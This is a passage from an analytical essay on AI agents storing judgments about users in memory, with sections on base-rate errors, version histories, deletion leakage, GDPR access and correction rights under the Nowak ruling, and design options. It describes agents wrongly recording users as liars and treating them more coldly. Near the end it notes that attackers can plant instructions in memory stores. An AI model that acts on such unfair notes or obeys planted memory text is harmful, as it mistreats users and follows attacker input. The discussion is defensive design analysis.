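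| What happened | Conversations | Notes saying "the user lied" |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate falsehood | 20 | 18 |
| Honest mistake | 200 | 50 |
| Neither | 780 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 |

Only 18 of the 68 accusations, or about 26%, are correct. The writer catches nearly every lie, but about three in four accusations are wrong because honest mistakes are ten times as common as lies. In this example, most accusations would be correct only if the writer mislabeled fewer than 9% of the honest mistakes.

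The accusation carries some information. Of the 220 false statements, 20 (9%) are lies, so a reader who trusts the writer's impression should raise the chance of a lie from 9% to 26%. But the sentence is worded as though the chance were 100%.

An event note lets the later session start from the 9% chance of a lie and look for better evidence. Suppose the note also records that the user's account switched off the test step just before the message, and that this happens with half of the lies but only 1% of the honest mistakes. Out of 20 lies and 200 honest mistakes, that leaves 10 lies and two mistakes, so the chance of a lie rises to 83%. If the user has instead explained that they opened the wrong results, the chance would presumably fall.

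A later session that reads an event note could still wrongly conclude that the user lied. But it would have the evidence in view, and if it didn't save the conclusion, the error would end with the session.

For most purposes, the later session doesn't need to decide whether the user lied. The statement was false in all 220 cases, so checking the log before the next merge is a good precaution whatever the reason. The check takes a moment and doesn't require thinking badly of the user.

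### What has to happen before a note affects someone

A note can change how an agent treats a person only if each of these things happens:

1. **A later session retrieves the note.** This is automatic for text that always loads. Otherwise it depends on an index line, a description or a search, and many notes probably never come up again.
2. **The system matches it to the right person.** In Claude Code, "the user" means whoever is typing, and the notes belong to a project folder on one computer. A colleague who borrows the computer could inherit the accusation. An agent with many users can also attach a note to the wrong account.
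3. **The model believes it.** In the study by Mao and colleagues, later answers relied on a user's doubtful claim in about two-thirds of the runs in which the agent had saved it. Those were claims by users, however, and a model may be more or less trusting of its own remarks about them.
4. **The model acts on it.** It could accept that someone lied in March and still help them plan a holiday in the usual way. Models seem to be poor at deciding when a memory applies, though. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports a gap of 40% to 90% in accuracy between mainstream models and people on that kind of decision, in tests about users' preferences.

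Liang and colleagues loaded their notes automatically, and Fang and colleagues put theirs in the prompt. Both studies therefore skip the first two conditions and measure what happens once a note is in the model's context. The average effect should be smaller in ordinary use, because some notes stay in storage, but it might not be smaller for a person whose note is in a block that loads every time.

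A person would have trouble noticing that a note about them has made an agent double-check their work or answer a little coldly, because they can't see how it would have answered without the note. A developer can find out by running the same request with and without the note, enough times to distinguish the note's effect from the ordinary variation in the model's answers.

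## How a recorded judgment can be seen, corrected and deleted

Someone who suspects that an agent has written something unfair about them can ask the agent what it recorded, but the answer may be wrong. The agent may not have loaded the note in that session, and agents make mistakes about their own memory. To be sure, the person needs to see the stored text, and whether they can depends mostly on who runs the agent.

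### The owner, the customer and the colleague

A programmer who runs Claude Code on their own laptop can delete a recorded judgment such as "The user lied about the tests" without asking anyone, if they think to look for it.

A company's customer usually has to ask the company to show, correct or delete a judgment recorded about them, and employees can depend on their employer in a similar way. Ding and colleagues describe a workplace product in which administrators configure memory and the organization's settings affect whether users can manage their saved memories.

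A colleague whom the user blamed for the skipped tests has the fewest options. They have never used the agent, so they would have to guess that a note exists and whose agent wrote it. Even a helpful company might not find the note if it is in the user's file and refers to the colleague only as "the person who runs the build server". If the company did find it, showing it to the colleague could reveal what the user said about them.

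### Tracing a note to its session

Knowing where a note came from helps when correcting it, and Anthropic's Managed Agents gives developers a fairly complete record of this. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, collections of text files that Claude reads and edits. Every change to a file adds a version to its history, and nobody can alter that version afterwards except to redact it (blank its contents).

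According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records what kind of change it was and who made it: an agent in a session, a human user, a program with its own account, or whoever used a particular access key. If a customer disputed "The user lied about the tests", a developer could:

1. list the versions of the file and find the earliest one with the accusation in it,
2. read the version before it, which might have the event note,
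3. take the session's ID from the version and open that session, if it still exists, and
4. search the logs of other sessions for any that read the file, since those sessions may have treated the customer differently.

The second step could show that a fair note became unfair in a rewrite, which the customer couldn't learn from the current text.

The history identifies the session but not the user who started it, so the developer has to look up the user separately. The session itself may have been deleted, even though its ID remains in the history. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. If an agent rewrote a file often, a customer who learned in June of an accusation recorded in March might find that the accusation remained but the note about the event behind it was gone. Developers can export versions to keep them longer.

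Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promotes the log as a way to tell "which agent and session a memory came from". The developer can use the log this way, but the customer sees it only if the company shares it.

### Review, locks and expiry dates

A user could also review notes before an agent changes them. The April copy of Claude Code's source code includes a command for this, available only to a user type called "ant", apparently Anthropic's own staff. Claude reads the user's instruction files and its own auto memory, then proposes which entries to move, merge or remove. The prompt instructs Claude to wait for the user's approval before changing anything, and the user can accept or reject each proposal separately.

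This gives the user a good opportunity to object to a note. But the review sorts entries by where they belong and whether they are duplicates, outdated or in conflict. It does not check whether a remark about a person is fair. "Uncertain patterns" stay in auto memory, and entries that stay get only a brief mention, so "user's test reports may be unreliable" could end up under the heading "No action needed".

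The review could favor the agent's account over the user's, because Claude should propose updating an instruction file when a newer auto-memory entry contradicts it. Suppose a user has written "I check the build log before reporting test results" in CLAUDE.md, and Claude later notes the opposite. Claude would treat the user's sentence as outdated and propose changing it. The user can refuse the change, but only if they notice it in the list.

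Other safeguards also work in some cases and fail in others:

- **Read-only text.** In a memory store, the file system enforces this setting, so the agent can't edit the text whatever its prompt says. The lock would protect an accusation just as well as a correction. A developer could use it to protect the person's side by keeping their explanation in a read-only store beside the agent's own notes. A later rewrite could then drop the explanation from the agent's notes but not from the locked store.
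- **Expiry dates.** These help the absent colleague most, because the note disappears without anyone having to find it. But if a rewrite restarts the clock, a reworded accusation can outlast the explanation that answered it. A merged note should therefore keep the earliest expiry date among its sources.
- **Links to evidence.** A link lets a reader check a note until the transcript behind it is gone. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe a system called Zep Agent Skills that handles this well for saved procedures. If someone deletes a record that a procedure relies on, the system removes the procedure from search until it has been repaired. An agent could treat judgments the same way and stop retrieving "The user lied" once the conversation was gone. A user who really had lied could then get rid of the warning by deleting the chat.

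Correcting the stored text is worthwhile because it can change how an agent behaves. Lin and colleagues, citing work by Mao and colleagues, report that agents relied less on a user's doubtful claim after someone had edited the notes about it. The effect might differ for an agent's opinion of someone.

### What remains after deletion

Deleting an accusation from an agent's memory often leaves traces of it elsewhere, because the agent may have used the note to write other text. According to Lin and colleagues, traces can remain in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, general lessons, shared stores and audit records. Several of the open-source agents that Feng and colleagues examined also keep old or deleted entries in storage.

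Deleting a file from an Anthropic memory store also leaves its earlier versions in the version history, including the one with the accusation. A developer has to redact those versions one by one, and can redact the current version only after replacing it or deleting the file. Redaction keeps the record of who made the change and when, but removes the text and the file's name, which can itself express a judgment (for example, `difficult_customers.md`).

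*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what an agent can still reveal after a deletion. The researchers gave an agent a made-up code, had the software copy the records into a summary, and deleted the record in which the code first appeared. They put a matched agent through the same steps without giving it the code, then asked each agent for the code directly.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 built from unfamiliar templates. The matched agents never produced it. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the summary was a word-for-word copy and the deletion was designed to leave it in place. But it shows that an agent can still reveal information after a successful deletion.

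A second experiment is more informative. Saleh and colleagues used codes with three parts and, in one condition, left only the separate parts in memory, along with the public rule for joining them. The two figures in each cell are for familiar and unfamiliar types of case:

| Model | Whole code left in memory | Only the three parts left | One part missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.8%, 58.7% | 81.7%, 61.5% | 0%, 0% |
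| Mistral | 100%, 72.1% | 99.0%, 85.6% | 0%, 0% |
| Phi-3 | 96.2%, 97.1% | 92.3%, 92.3% | 0%, 0% |

In the middle condition, searching the memory for the complete code would have found nothing, yet the models usually gave the right answer. Qwen did better with the parts than with the whole code, so the score depends on more than whether the information is in the memory.

When one part was missing, no model recovered the complete code, but each of the other two parts still appeared in at least 66% of cases. Unlike a code, which is useless with a part missing, a judgment can still do harm after losing most of its words. If an agent deletes "The user lied about the tests" but keeps "confirm this user's claims independently", the user will notice little difference.

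A test of a deletion can miss information that is still there. With one answer format, Mistral's official recovery rate was zero because the scoring software looked for the answer in the wrong field, although 77 of the model's 104 raw replies to familiar cases included the code. Similarly, a company that searched its notes for "lied" could miss "not straight with us about the tests".

The leak stopped completely when the software also deleted every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. But the benchmark had a complete list of which records went into which summary, and many memory systems lack such a list. The study also used small models and artificial codes, so its percentages can't be applied to opinions about people.

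### The price of a thorough deletion

Deleting everything derived from a note can destroy a lot of unrelated memory. Lin and colleagues describe a test of LinEra, a system that treats each stored memory as dependent on everything in the model's context when the memory was written. When the model summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it wrote each memory from only four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8%.

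Before the system rebuilt the lost memories, a standard score for the accuracy of the agent's answers to later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the smaller windows. This is a good practical reason to write short notes about single events, because a person can then have one removed without the agent forgetting most of what it knew about the project.

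A deleted judgment can also come back. A developer who restores an earlier version of the memory to fix another fault may restore the judgment with it, so Lin and colleagues require any restored copy to omit anything deleted since it was saved. If the conversation is still in storage, a later consolidation pass could also produce the same judgment from it again. The person therefore has to delete both the note and the conversation. Ding and colleagues found that ChatGPT, for example, has separate deletion steps for saved memories, chats, files and connected apps.

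### Opinions as personal data in European law

In the European Union, a person can often demand to see what an organization has recorded about them. The most relevant ruling on opinions is the EU Court of Justice's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017).

Peter Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed the same open-book exam four times. In 2010 he asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it had about him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, arguing that a script wasn't personal data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed. Nowak's challenge reached the Irish Supreme Court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

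The court ruled that both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It held that the term covers subjective information "in the form of opinions and assessments", as long as it relates to the person through its content, purpose or effect. The comments assessed Nowak's performance, the institute had collected them for that purpose, and they could affect his career.

The note "The user lied about the tests" would seem to qualify easily as personal data, because it is about the user and could change how an agent treats them. The examiner in Nowak was human, so applying the ruling to a model's notes is an inference, but the court's definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the information. The person must also be identifiable, which is simple to establish for a note linked to a customer account and harder for a note about "the user" on a shared computer.

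The court added that the same comment can be personal data about several people, since an examiner's remarks also relate to the examiner. Likewise, a note that a user called a colleague lazy could be personal data about both of them. The colleague may have a right to see the note, but giving them a copy must not harm the rights of others, and the user may have expected the complaint to stay private.

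### Correcting an opinion

The court decided *Nowak* under an older directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in 2018, and Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak*, a legal commentary, treats the ruling as still relevant to the GDPR's principles. Four of the regulation's rules matter most here:

- **Accuracy.** An organization must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data.
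- **Access.** A person can ask whether an organization holds data about them and get a copy.
- **Rectification.** A person can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own.
- **Erasure.** A person can have data deleted in certain cases, for example when the organization no longer needs it for the purpose it was collected for.

These rights don't let people change a record just because they dislike it. The CJEU noted that Nowak couldn't use rectification to correct his wrong exam answers, because an exam is meant to find out what a candidate knows, and the mistakes show that. Similarly, if the user did write that the skipped tests had passed, an event note saying so is accurate, even if it is embarrassing. The user could still have their explanation added, on the ground that the note is incomplete without it.

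The court also gave examples of real inaccuracies, each with a close counterpart in agent memory. Someone might mix up two candidates' scripts, as an agent might attach a note to the wrong account. Part of a script might go missing, as an agent might drop the user's explanation when shortening a note. A comment might fail to record what the examiner thought, which is roughly what happens when an agent rewrites "the log lists the test step as skipped" as "the user lied".

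This last example also shows how hard it is to correct an opinion. A company could argue that "User's reports are unreliable" accurately records what the model concluded, even if the conclusion was unfair. "The user lied about the tests" is easier to challenge because it makes a factual claim, which is false if the user believed the tests had passed. The company probably couldn't prove that the user lied, and the user might have trouble proving otherwise. Adding a statement would be the most realistic remedy in many such disputes.

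The user may do better to ask why the company needs the judgment at all. The court assessed accuracy in light of the data's purpose, which for an exam is to judge people. A coding agent's memory is meant to help with later work, so a company can easily explain why its agent should know that the tests for one change never ran, but it would struggle to explain why it needs a judgment of the user's honesty.

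The user's case for deletion also gets stronger with time. The court suggested that an institute no longer needs an identifiable script once the exam is closed and nobody can challenge the result. By the same reasoning, a note about the 3 March change loses much of its purpose once the tests have run and the change has been merged.

### Private use, and what regulators have said

The GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does purely for personal or household purposes. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to organize family life, and whose agent notes that a neighbor is always late, probably doesn't have to answer a request from the neighbor. The exemption doesn't cover a freelancer who uses the same agent to keep notes on clients, or a company that stores memories for users on its servers. Void would also be a poor fit for the exemption, because it talks to strangers in public and its operator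 publishes copies of its memory.

Data protection authorities have begun to address agents. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, a law firm's overview, lists publications from the European Data Protection Supervisor in November 2025 and from the British, Spanish and Turkish authorities in the first three months of 2026. The British report isn't formal guidance, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*.

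*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), advises organizations to design agent memory from the start so that people can exercise all their GDPR rights over it, including access, correction and erasure. A developer who adds a delete button after launch, with no record of which summaries came from which notes, would have trouble meeting that standard.

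AEPD also expects stored information, including summaries, to be up to date and free of contradictions, particularly if an agent will use it to draw conclusions or make decisions about people. It describes logs as a "shadow memory" that can help an organization audit its agent but can also become a form of surveillance. It warns of feedback loops, in which an agent can reinforce a mistaken view by storing text it has generated and later using it to generate more. The guidance is for organizations and doesn't cover home use, although AEPD notes that legal duties may arise there too.

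### Three designs for the skipped tests

A developer could respond to all this by forbidding judgments, by storing events with their evidence, or by letting the agent record judgments and showing them to the person. After the skipped tests, the results might look like this:

| Design | What the agent stores | What the user can do about it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgments | "Check the build log before merging", or nothing | Very little, since the note doesn't mention them | The agent may lose a useful warning |
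| Events with evidence | The user's message, the date, the log entry and any explanation | Check the log, add an explanation, or ask for deletion once the matter is closed | The file is longer and has more personal data in it |
| Open judgments with a right of reply | "I think the user misreported the tests", followed by the user's reply | Read the judgment and answer it | The user may read a false and insulting accusation |

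A ban on recording judgments is the simplest option to run, and if it covers everyone, it also protects the absent colleague. But a user can hardly ask a company to correct "Check the build log before merging", because that is good advice for any user.

Storing events gives the user something specific to dispute. But a file with a dated entry for every mistake can read like a disciplinary record, and an employer with access to it could use it as one. The agent should record only events that affect later work, give each an expiry date, and also note when the user's reports were right.

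Open judgments are the most honest design in one respect, since users can see the opinions that may be affecting them, but they are also the most likely to hurt someone. In the invented example of 1,000 conversations, the agent wrote "the user lied" 68 times and was wrong 50 times. Under this design, 50 people who had made an honest mistake would learn that an agent they rely on had recorded them as liars, and the 18 who had lied would learn what the agent had noticed. Hiding the notes would spare those 50 people the insult, but the notes would be just as unfair and the agent might still act on them.

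Models might also soften their notes if they know the user will read them. That could make the notes fairer, or it could produce more suspicion that is politely worded and therefore hard to challenge.

The reply also creates a security problem. Anthropic warns that an attacker can plant text in a memory store and that later sessions read this text as trusted memory. A reply box gives every user a way to put text there, so the software would have to present the reply as the user's statement and keep the agent from following instructions in it. Void's rule of giving priority to the user's version would settle disputes quickly, but it would also let a dishonest user clear their record. The colleague who never used the agent also can't reply to a note they have never seen.

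For a coding agent, storing events still seems the best default, because users can see what a later check is based on without being called liars. Open judgments make more sense where an organization has to decide something about a person anyway, such as whether a customer's refund claims are fraudulent. In that case, the customer needs to know the accusation to answer it, and someone at the company should read the evidence before the agent acts.
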